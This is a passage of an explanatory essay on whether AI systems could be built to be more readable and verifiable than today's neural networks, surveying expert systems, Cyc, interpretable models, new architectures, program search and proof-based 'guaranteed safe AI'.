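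The optimist also lists large programs that are useful and far more readable than neural networks, even though no one person understands all of their code. They include the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator. These are good counterexamples to another commenter's slogan that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Byrnes suggests a weaker version, that such a model is too simple for human-level AI. The programs don't refute this version, because people wrote them and each covers a limited subject. Nobody has built a probabilistic program with the abilities of a large language model, so the size of M is unknown.

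### Whether matrices are the most readable option

A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, argued in 2023 that matrices may be the most readable route to general intelligence. The argument has three premises:

1. General intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, similar units connected to one another. All intelligent animals have brains of this kind. In vision, speech and translation, networks overtook programs that specialists had spent many years developing.
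2. Among the systems of this kind that people know to be possible, networks that multiply matrices are the easiest to study. Brain cells fire at different times instead of in step, and if a network's weights were physical connections in a device, even reading their strengths could be a huge task.
3. Large networks are hard to read mainly because of their subject matter. A model that predicts human text as well as GPT-4 has to represent almost everything people write about, so it would be hard to read in any form.

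1a3orn concludes that substantially easier alternatives probably don't exist, and that talk of them distracts people with options they don't have.

The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks because, as one commenter observes, evolution works through small changes and might never produce a design that works only when all its parts are in place. The history of software is better evidence, and it is consistent with the examples from Sutton in the previous section. The premise about matrices is only a comparison with brains and brain-like hardware, which is a low standard.

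One objection to the premise about subject matter is a thought experiment in which a vast team of programmers writes a chatbot as good as ChatGPT in neat, well-commented Python. It would have a chess engine, an algebra package, a routine for checking whether words rhyme, and a giant list of facts, including "penguins live in Antarctica". If someone changed this to "penguins live in Canada", penguins would start to appear in the chatbot's poems about Canada, and it would speculate that Canadians once ate them. This chatbot would cover the same subjects as ChatGPT, yet people could read its code and change it predictably.

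The objection works only if such a program is possible, which the commenter leaves open. The amount of code is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, because AI agents can now write large programs such as the verifier Vibecheck. But programmers would also need to know what to write, and although they can test for a rhyme, they don't know how to specify what makes a poem good.

Modular addition is another reason to doubt that subject matter is the main difficulty. The task takes one line of code, but researchers needed years to explain how even very small networks do it. A commenter who agrees with 1a3orn that there are no good alternatives similarly blames much of the difficulty on the confusing ways networks represent information. Networks often pack several features into the same units, for example. Any capable model would be long because human text covers so much, but the form of a neural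 network makes even a simple calculation hard to read.

### Restricting how a system is built

A 2025 reply to Byrnes drew on a principle from engineering. People who want a complex system to be secure usually restrict the methods they use to build it, rather than building it in an arbitrary way and then trying to prove it secure.

In a programming language where the number of times each loop repeats must be fixed before the loop starts, every program eventually stops, so nobody has to check. If the language also allows loops that repeat until some condition holds, programmers can write the Collatz program, and no general method can determine which programs stop. But restricting the language to fixed loops also excludes some useful programs.

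On this view, the trouble with a large network is how it was made. Gradient descent on internet text has no known property that makes its results safe, and checking billions of weights afterwards may be hopeless. Byrnes gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of a program. Programmers can easily make sure their own code has none, but ruling one out in a stranger's finished program is very hard. Having the source code helps but doesn't guarantee success.

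The principle explains why a different method might be better even if it produced systems as large as today's networks. To apply it to AI, people need to know which property they want and which restrictions guarantee it. They know both when they want a program that always stops, but they can't yet define precisely what it means for an AI never to deceive its users, and they have no list of permitted parts that would ensure it.

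### What happened to large sets of rules

Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, are a test of these arguments. They stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules that people wrote in familiar words, so they had all the labels that Wentworth's anonymous nodes lack.

MYCIN, an early expert system developed at Stanford University, diagnosed infectious diseases. One of its rules applied to patients with bacterial meningitis who were taking corticosteroids, when there was only circumstantial evidence about the cause. It assigned a strength of 0.4 to the possibility that the organism was *E. coli*, and strengths of 0.2 and 0.1 to two other bacteria. When MYCIN asked a question, doctors could type "why" to see which rule required the answer.

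These explanations turned out to be shallow. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The rules didn't record why steroids make certain bacteria more likely, so students couldn't learn this from the teaching program. MYCIN also checked whether a patient had meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, but only the person who had put the conditions in that order knew why. Some rules existed only to control when others ran. Although each rule was readable, people who hadn't written the rules found it hard to change them.

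A much larger expert system, XCON, checked orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose from many components, and some orders left out essential parts or included incompatible ones. XCON corrected the orders and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. Several attempts to automate this with conventional programs had failed. By 1986, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

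XCON was less successful as a readable system. Stephen Polit, who worked at DEC, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that it had about 750 rules when it arrived from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help before they could maintain it themselves, and by then it had about 1,000 rules. By about 1984 it had 2,500. DEC set up a training programme for maintainers of expert systems, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of such a system.

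*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which is roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, and started writing a replacement in it.

Part of this work was unavoidable, because any system would have needed new facts as DEC kept changing its products. But the form of the rules made it harder. In a system like XCON, each rule can change the information that other rules respond to, so anyone adding a rule has to consider how it will affect the rest. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that DEC's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so the company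 divided the rules into modules for different specialists.

Wright and colleagues built a similar system, PROSE, for telephone equipment at AT&T, but they wrote its knowledge in a limited language called C-Classic, which has no "not" and no full version of "or". Its designers left these out partly to keep automatic reasoning tractable. A typical entry limits the number of circuit packs of one kind to seven minus the number of another kind, because the two kinds share a shelf with seven slots. The software can detect contradictions between entries, often before anyone runs the system.

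Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's. Wright and colleagues found that engineers and business staff could understand the entries with a little help, and that the automatic checks made maintenance easier. They didn't measure how much easier, and they were assessing their own system. They also had to let programmers add calculations in C, a general-purpose language, where C-Classic wasn't enough. Still, PROSE is good evidence for restricted construction in a narrow field where official documents already describe what is allowed.

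### Cyc

The most ambitious attempt to write down knowledge by hand was Cyc, a project covering common sense in general, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and led for nearly four decades. Its statements include "You have to be awake to eat" (Lenat, 1995). Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions, which took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million, or about $7 per assertion.

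Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain how such a system reasons. Suppose it has to decide whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It has general statements in formal logic, including these:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
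- People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that the person isn't smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. It concludes from the first two statements that people love their daughters, and therefore that this person loves this daughter. After about six more steps, it concludes that the person is smiling, which contradicts the assumption. The list of steps fully explains how the program reached its conclusion, and the source of each statement is on record.

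This makes individual mistakes easy to trace. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after being melted into slag. Its knowledge base included the fact that bronze is still bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc used an organisational chart to identify a possible case of insider dealing. The chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. Anyone who doubts the inference can see which step to dispute.

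Readable steps don't make the conclusion reliable, however. Most of Cyc's statements are true only by default, and it often produces arguments with a hundred steps. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, the whole argument would be right only about 37% of the time.

Cyc also became harder to navigate as it grew. Each assertion belongs to a context, because a statement can be true in one period or belief system and false in another. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, some 50 levels down in a hierarchy, and a trained specialist could easily need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion. Byrnes argues that hand-written knowledge on this scale becomes inscrutable. This is a fair description of everything Cyc might conclude, but too strong for a single line of its reasoning.

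Good general rules can greatly reduce the number of assertions. Cyc would have needed around 100 million separate statements, such as "no moose is a mouse", to keep the 10,000 most common types of living thing distinct. Instead, its developers gave it the biological classification system and a single rule that two groups share no members unless one is part of the other. Biologists had already worked out that classification, but for most everyday knowledge the developers had to find the generalisations themselves. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams usually got less done in total.

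Speed was another difficulty. Lenat wanted a logic that could express almost anything people say, including statements about what one country wants another to believe. He and his colleagues included a general theorem prover, a program that can in principle work on any of Cyc's assertions. It was so slow that more than a million queries in a row that relied on it timed out, and they eventually turned it off. Cyc instead uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, up from 20 in 1989, and many of them represent the same knowledge in their own way. PROSE avoided the speed problem by using a language too limited to express common-sense knowledge.

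Lenat expected Cyc to eventually contain enough knowledge to learn by reading, and then by running its own experiments. In 2001, when it had 1.5 million assertions, he predicted that by 2007 it would have 100 million and about as much knowledge as a typical person. Liu concludes that the project failed, because the repeatedly promised breakthrough never came. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus still considered Cyc's explicit reasoning valuable, but recommended combining it with language models.

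Cyc is strong evidence against writing general intelligence by hand, because Lenat's team worked on it for decades. It is weaker evidence against logic as a format, since a computer might learn logical statements far faster than people can write them. But then nobody would have chosen what the symbols mean, so Wentworth's problem with labels would return.

### Models made to be read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has the more limited aim of getting people to use readable models for important decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, grant bail or take a biopsy. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she rejects the common assumption that a model has to be opaque to be accurate.

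Rudin's interest began with a project to predict which of Manhattan's manholes would catch fire or explode, as about 1% of them did each year. The electricity company's data were messy, and some of its accounting records went back to the 1890s. She and her colleagues cleaned the data and produced very small models that the company's staff could follow. When the staff saw that one model used the number of neutral cables, they said this couldn't be right, and the database turned out to have a flaw. Testing an opaque model on more records from the same database might never have revealed the problem.

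The inputs to these models were already meaningful, since everyone at the company knew what a neutral cable was. Photographs are harder because a single pixel means almost nothing alone. For mammograms, Rudin's group therefore trained neural networks to compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. A doctor can look at the two parts and judge whether the comparison makes sense. Her group later adapted the method to brain recordings from critically ill patients, which took no more than a couple of months. Rudin reports that these networks have lost no accuracy compared with the standard results in computer vision.

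This is her assessment of her own group's work, but it supports the idea of restricted construction, because the design makes the network produce a reason that people can check. Part of the network is still opaque. A doctor can see which old image the network matched, but not necessarily how its layers computed the similarity.

Rudin opposes the common practice of training an opaque model and then explaining its decisions with a simpler one. She argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if they were always right, people could use them instead of the model. If a simple explanation matches a loan model's decisions for 95 applicants out of 100, the other five get a reason that doesn't lead to the decision they received. Nanda and colleagues could use their explanation of modular addition in place of the network's own scores because the explanation was almost perfect.

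Her argument is convincing for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but some explanations cover only one decision. For example, "these five facts guarantee a refusal" can be exactly true even though it doesn't describe how the model treats other applicants. Such a statement is easy to prove for a single decision tree or linear model, but proving it for a neural network can take too long.

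Rudin acknowledges that readable models are harder to train, because developers have to think about the reasoning as well as the result. She used to think this extra work was unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising. ChatGPT changed her mind, because she thinks opaque language and image generators are harder to control and could spread dangerous misinformation faster. She says people are still working on readable language models, and that systems like ChatGPT are very difficult to understand.

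## Proposed successors to today's networks

Rudin's readable networks each do one job, such as comparing mammograms. General-purpose systems are harder to replace, and the proposals differ in how much of today's technology they would keep. Some change how a network stores information from a long text or the order in which it generates text. Others restrict the weights so that people can read them, use a network to write a program that then runs without it, or pair a network with a proof.

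### What the strongest systems use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the full designs of their best models. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, the models behind Claude and ChatGPT are transformers. More is known about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading one in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the best closed models, measured by how long open models take to match closed models' scores.

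Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion for any one token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. Nearly every layer contains 896 separate blocks of units, called experts, and a small routing calculation picks 16 of them for each token. Of the model's 93 attention layers, 24 look back at up to 2,048 selected earlier tokens, and the other 69 use a newer mechanism with a fixed-size memory. Another recent model, GLM-5.4, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice.

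These changes are substantial, but they leave the overall architecture familiar. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how similar in structure the leading open models of 2024 and 2025 are to GPT-2, from 2019. People who want a more radical redesign mostly want more capable or cheaper systems, and any gain in ease of analysis would be a by-product. The company Pathway, for example, calls its BDH-CQ model "post-transformer". With 150 million weights, it solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of finding rules from examples. Live Science reports that a small OpenAI model did slightly better at about 11 times the cost, and that many models do much better.

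### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Ordinary attention keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A state-space layer instead keeps a list of numbers of fixed length, called the state, and updates it at each token. With a single number h, the simplest update is

h_t = a·h_(t−1) + b·x_t,

where x_t is the current input. If a is 0.9, b is 1 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the state goes 1, 0.9, 0.81. An input from k steps ago always contributes 0.9^k of its original value, so the formula immediately shows how quickly the layer forgets.

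Layers this simple make poor language models because they forget important and unimportant words at the same rate. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) lets a and b depend on the current token, so the layer can keep a name and drop a filler word. This made state-space models competitive on language, but the rate of forgetting now depends on the text and the trained weights, and nobody can know it in advance.

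The newer layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro belong to a related family. Their state is a matrix S that works as a lookup table. Each token supplies a key k, which determines where to write, and a value v, which is what to store. Leaving out a factor that makes old entries fade, the update is

S ← S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ.

Here Sk is the value the table currently returns for the key k, so the bracket is its error. The update is exactly one step of gradient descent on the loss ½|Sk − v|², with learning rate β. If β is 1 and k has length 1, the table returns v for that key right after the update. The layer therefore trains a small linear model as it processes its input, and theorists can solve linear models. But the keys, values and learning rates come from other layers with billions of trained weights, which the solution for S does not describe.

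A fixed memory also limits how much a model can retain. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values, so it can't distinguish all texts longer than b bits, let alone repeat them. Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that one team found linear attention (the family that includes these lookup tables) fine for regular prompts but inaccurate on reasoning and on conversations with several turns. Developers therefore tend to mix fixed-memory layers with standard attention layers. One NVIDIA model has 40 state-space layers and 8 attention layers.

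Models that mix attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size state are slightly harder to understand than models that use only attention. In an attention layer, researchers can read off how much each earlier token contributed to a result. A fixed-size state merges these contributions, so researchers have to reconstruct them. The mixture is no easier to verify, because both kinds of layer multiply quantities that depend on the input, and fixing which units are on no longer reduces the network to a linear formula.

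### Writing in a different order

Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a noisy or blank passage and improves all of it over several rounds. In a common version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text and the network learns to fill them in. To write, it starts with every position blank, fills in those where its predictions have the highest probability, and repeats until the passage is complete.

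Filling several blanks at once is fast but can produce mismatches. Suppose two adjacent blanks should read "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. If the network picks each word separately, half of its answers will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling fewer blanks per round reduces the problem but uses up the time saved.

The network that does the filling can be an ordinary transformer. DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, is a transformer with 25.2 billion weights built from an existing Gemma 4 model, according to NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026). All the difficulties of interpreting or verifying a transformer therefore remain.

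The exact probability of a text is harder to calculate for a diffusion model than for a left-to-right model. In a left-to-right model, it is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. A diffusion model could have filled in the same text in many orders (more than 3.6 million for ten tokens), so researchers usually calculate a bound on the loss instead of the loss itself. Scaling laws and generalisation bounds both use the loss, so the theory of training is a little less exact for diffusion models.

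### Predictive world models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that making language models bigger won't be enough to reach human-level AI. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Transformer's overview of such projects, a JEPA predicts a compressed description of what it will observe instead of every pixel or word. For example, a model given video of a tree in the wind needn't predict how each leaf will move.

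If x is the part of a video that the network sees, y the part it doesn't, E the network that produces descriptions and P the one that predicts them, the loss is

|P(E(x)) − E(y)|².

E could make this zero by describing everything as 0, so designers have to prevent that collapse. A common method calculates E(y) with a second copy of E that changes more slowly. But then the target moves during training, and the weights no longer follow the slope of one fixed loss, as most of the theory of training assumes they do.

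A JEPA can also plan. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before. Its planner tries out sequences of actions inside the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the description of a goal picture. As in the division described earlier, a large part predicts and a small part chooses, and the rule for choosing fits on one line.

However, the rule refers to descriptions that nobody can read. E reduces computation by omitting details, and if it omits whether a glass is cracked, the planner will treat a cracked glass and a sound one as the same result. To know what the robot is aiming at, people would have to find out what E ignores, which is an ordinary neural network interpretability problem. V-JEPA 2 itself uses transformers. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to extend the approach to abstract causes and effects, but *Transformer* notes that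 simulating actions in advance still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Some researchers put readability first. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Spreading one feature over many units is a large part of what makes ordinary networks confusing, and it is harder when each unit has few connections.

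The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze every other part of the network at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network with the same loss on code. Performance fell badly when the researchers removed only the circuit, so the model was using it.

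The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might have found the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

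Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so longer text dilutes it. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two among 40 tokens average 0.05, the same as one among 20. The researchers correctly predicted that long lists would cause the model to make errors, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts a new failure, and does so in models other than the one it came from, is much better supported than one that only fits the examples used to find it.

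At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improves both capability and readability, but hardware that multiplies whole matrices then does much of its work on zeros. Gao and colleagues call the models extremely inefficient and think they are unlikely ever to match the strongest systems. They haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro uses thousands of times as many for each token. Each of the three circuits they explained by hand took a researcher about a day, even though they chose ones that looked simple.

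They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between the two at every layer, so that the sparse model could serve as a readable copy. The results are preliminary. Rudin's objection to stand-in explanations also applies, because the copy will mislead people wherever it differs from the original.

Finding a small circuit for one task doesn't show what else its weights do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify those places. The function passed if restoring the weight only at the places it selected recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most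 25%. They then repeated the test on fresh text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models share an architecture, so the gap between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity itself helps. The result is still far from a readable model, because most nonzero weights failed the stricter test even in the best case, and a description that passes identifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

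Sparse networks can still be hard to verify in the worst case. The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas are hard to check even though they are sparse, with the unit for each clause taking only three inputs.

### Concepts in the middle of the network

Another approach makes a network base its answer on concepts that people chose. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict a list of named concepts from an image and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. For photographs of 200 bird species, the concepts included wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network got 17.5% of the test photographs wrong, compared with 19.9% for the concept network when its two stages were trained together and about 24% when they were trained separately.

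Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays. A doctor could also correct the network's concepts. If it wrongly reported a bone spur, the doctor could change that entry and the grade would change with it. Correcting two concepts per image cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

The labels can still mislead. A network may output 0.73 for "black wing" instead of yes or no, and it can learn to pass on information unrelated to wings in the extra digits. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) documents this leakage. The problem is the same as with Wentworth's mislabelled "tree", except that here training produces it. The first stage, from pixels to concepts, is also as opaque as any other image network. Someone also has to write the list of concepts, which is feasible for birds and knees but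 not for everything people ask a chatbot.

Bryon Aragam of the University of Chicago is more optimistic. He told Chicago Booth, the university's business school, that people can build the biggest, deepest network they like and "still have interpretability baked in from the beginning." His work combines the usual training with a requirement that the internal variables form a causal diagram, whose arrows can't form a loop. If fire causes the alarm, the alarm can't also cause the fire. Older methods treated each arrow as either present or absent, which gradient descent can't adjust gradually. Aragam and his colleagues found a smooth penalty that is zero only when there are no loops.

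His group adds a small "context module" to a large model instead of retraining it from scratch. The module turns the model's internal variables into a few adjustable controls, such as one for colour. This would make some behaviour easier to steer. But the model still contains the original network, with its millions or billions of weights, and a control for colour doesn't reveal what else that network computes.

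In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train networks to give a reason with each answer. An extra output marks a small set of inputs as the reason, and training penalises the network if the set is large or if changing the other inputs changes the answer. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. A reason is guaranteed if it fixes the answer whatever the other inputs are. For ReLU networks with n inputs, they proved that finding a guaranteed reason within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest possible size is as hard as the Σ₂ᴾ problems in the earlier table. Their method avoids searching for a reason afterwards, but its reasons aren't guaranteed, because training tests only some of the possible changes to the other inputs.

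### Adding up curves

Neural additive models keep the guarantee by limiting what the model can do. A separate small network processes each input, and the model adds up the results, so people can plot each input's effect as a curve. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the smallest set of input values that guarantees a decision.

Suppose a loan model approves an application when its total is at least 0, and one applicant's total is 4. A verifier first calculates how much each input could lower the total by varying within its permitted range. Suppose these amounts are 5, 3, 1 and 0.5. Varying the last two inputs can lower the total by at most 1.5, so the loan would still be approved. Varying any three could lower it by at least 4.5, which would take the total below 0. The smallest guaranteed explanation therefore fixes two inputs.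 Because the inputs are in order of importance, a program can find the cut-off by repeated halving, which takes about 10 checks for 1,000 inputs. The method for general networks can need exponentially many checks.

The curves are easy to plot, but they still need checking because the plots can mislead. In a credit data set, a user might conclude from the plots that one input determines a decision, when small changes to either of two others could reverse it. Plots made from sampled points can also miss a narrow dip in a curve.

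The model can't represent interactions between inputs, so it can't compute even "exactly one of two", the task of the two-unit network. Let the curves be f1 and f2, with any constant included in f1. The totals f1(0) + f2(0) and f1(1) + f2(1) must both be below the threshold, while f1(0) + f2(1) and f1(1) + f2(0) must both reach it. But the two pairs have the same sum, so this is impossible, however elaborate the curves are.

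One more layer fixes this. The first layer adds the inputs, and the second applies a curve g with g(0) = 0, g(1) = 1 and g(2) = 0. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) stack layers of this kind. They are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from addition and functions of one variable. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced these networks in *KAN* (2024). They put an adjustable curve on every connection where an ordinary network has a single weight. After training, they try to replace each curve with a familiar function, such as a square or a sine, so that the network becomes a formula.

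On a problem from knot theory, a KAN with about 200 adjustable numbers reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for an earlier ordinary network with about 300,000. The researchers also reported that KANs usually trained about ten times more slowly than ordinary networks with as many adjustable numbers. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) compared the two designs at equal size or equal computation and found that KANs were better at representing formulas but generally worse on images, text and sound.

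This is roughly what one would expect if KANs are readable where the answer is a short formula. There is no short formula for recognising a cat, and a million curves are no easier to follow than a million weights. KANs don't avoid hard verification problems either, because a curve can have the shape of a ReLU, so every ReLU network is also a KAN.

### Programs written by networks

A network can also write a program that performs the task in its place. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), by Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described FunSearch, which alternates between a language model that proposes short programs and an evaluator that runs and scores them. FunSearch then adds the highest-scoring programs to the prompt as examples for the next round.

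One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three points lie on a line. Each program ranked the points, and a fixed procedure went through them in that order, adding each point unless it would form a line with two already chosen. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. People could read the winning program and check the set without trusting the language model.

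Neurosymbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit rules, divide the work in a similar way. AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues presented in 2024, solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. A rule-based program derived every consequence it could from the diagram. When those consequences didn't solve the problem, a language model added a point or line to the diagram. A bad addition wasted time but couldn't make the proof wrong.

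Both systems leave the network as opaque as before but keep its mistakes out of the final result. This works when something other than the network can check the result. A program can count points in a grid or check a step in geometry, but there is no such test for whether advice to a grieving person was kind. The chatbot written in neat Python, described earlier, has the same problem.

The length of the code is a further problem. Someone who could carefully check 1,000 lines a day would need almost three years to check a million, and an agent can write them much faster. The code may also contain mistakes or hidden functions, like any stranger's program, so people might accept only programs that are in a restricted language or come with a proof. And if the network keeps writing new code while the system runs, the system loses all its advantage over a network, because the next program depends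 on the network's weights.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan to use proofs is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for three things:

- a specification, which states mathematically what effects are acceptable
- a world model, which describes how actions affect the world, including what is uncertain
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't

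A water tank shows how this can work without anyone understanding the AI. The specification is that the water never rises above 100 cm. In the world model, the pump adds u cm at each step, with u chosen by the controller, and a drain removes between 0 and 2 cm. The controller can be any neural network. A small checking program between the controller and the pump changes u to 0 whenever the current height plus u is more than 100. If the water is at or below 100 cm now, it will still be so after the next step, and therefore after every later step. This two-line proof doesn't use the network's weights.

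Now suppose the tank has no lid and it rains. The proof is still valid, but the water can rise above 100 cm because the world model left out rain. This is Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. He argues that people can't model the most serious threats well enough, such as the effect of a new molecule on human bodies, or measure the starting conditions precisely enough. A proof about a machine also applies only if the machine matches its description, so someone has to inspect it.

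Supporters accept that no model is perfect, so their proposal allows models that include a measure of their own uncertainty and models that are conservative rather than exact. Suppose the tank's designers allow for up to 1 cm of rain per step and stop the pump at 99 cm. Rain alone could still fill the tank, so they would also need a bigger drain. The corrected proof would still assume that no more than 1 cm of rain falls per step. People can choose such limits for a tank from experience, but for an AI that gives medical, legal and political advice, it is hard even to list what would need limits.

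Byrnes's dilemma also applies to the world model. If a computer learns a model large enough to cover everything an AI might affect, people may not be able to tell whether it leaves something out, such as rain. The specification has the same problem, because words such as "harm" and "consent" have to refer to something in the model.

The proposal is therefore most convincing for limited systems in well-understood surroundings. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under Dalrymple's direction, for uses such as managing electricity grids. The programme has since focused more on general mathematical tools for writing and checking models, and less on developing its own AI systems. Nobody has yet applied the full scheme to an AI with broad abilities.

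### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, the labour required was enough reason to reject such plans. Around 2009, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years.

AI has changed this. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished the work in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. A small program checks every step, so the agents' own reliability hardly matters.

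Proofs of this length now take weeks, so work that nobody would have paid for before, such as proving properties of ordinary software, may become routine. The checking program on the water tank and the systems that control what an AI agent may read, run or send are software of this kind. Restricted construction is therefore much more practical than it was for the builders of seL4.

A faster prover doesn't make proofs shorter, though. The small irregularities that weakened the guarantees of Gross and colleagues would limit it just as much. For verification in general, complexity theorists widely believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, some networks have safety properties for which no proof of moderate length exists, however capable the prover.

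A proof also doesn't show that people asked for the right thing. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. This problem hardly arose in Axiom Math's project because mathematicians had agreed on the definition of a finite simple group long before the agents started, but there is no such agreed definition of a cat or of deception.

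AI systems can also help by drafting specifications and looking for absurd ways to satisfy them, such as returning an empty list. But someone still has to decide whether the draft expresses what people want, and a specification too long to read would itself be opaque. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most when the requirement is short and definite and only the proof is long.

### Whether different designs learn the same thing

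Some evidence suggests that the choice of design matters less than this section has assumed, at least among trained networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality as they improve.

The researchers tested this with pictures and their captions. A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each pair, the researchers found the ten nearest other pictures in the vision model and the ten nearest other captions in the language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both sets. Better language models had more overlap with the vision models. The highest overlap was about 16%, well above the 1% or so expected by chance with around a thousand pairs, but most of the neighbours still differed.

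Image generators provide more striking evidence. Simon and colleagues describe different architectures producing near-identical pictures. Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on collections of face photographs that had no pictures in common. With 100,000 photographs each, the networks turned the same noise into almost the same new face. Networks trained on only a few photographs each reproduced their own training photographs.

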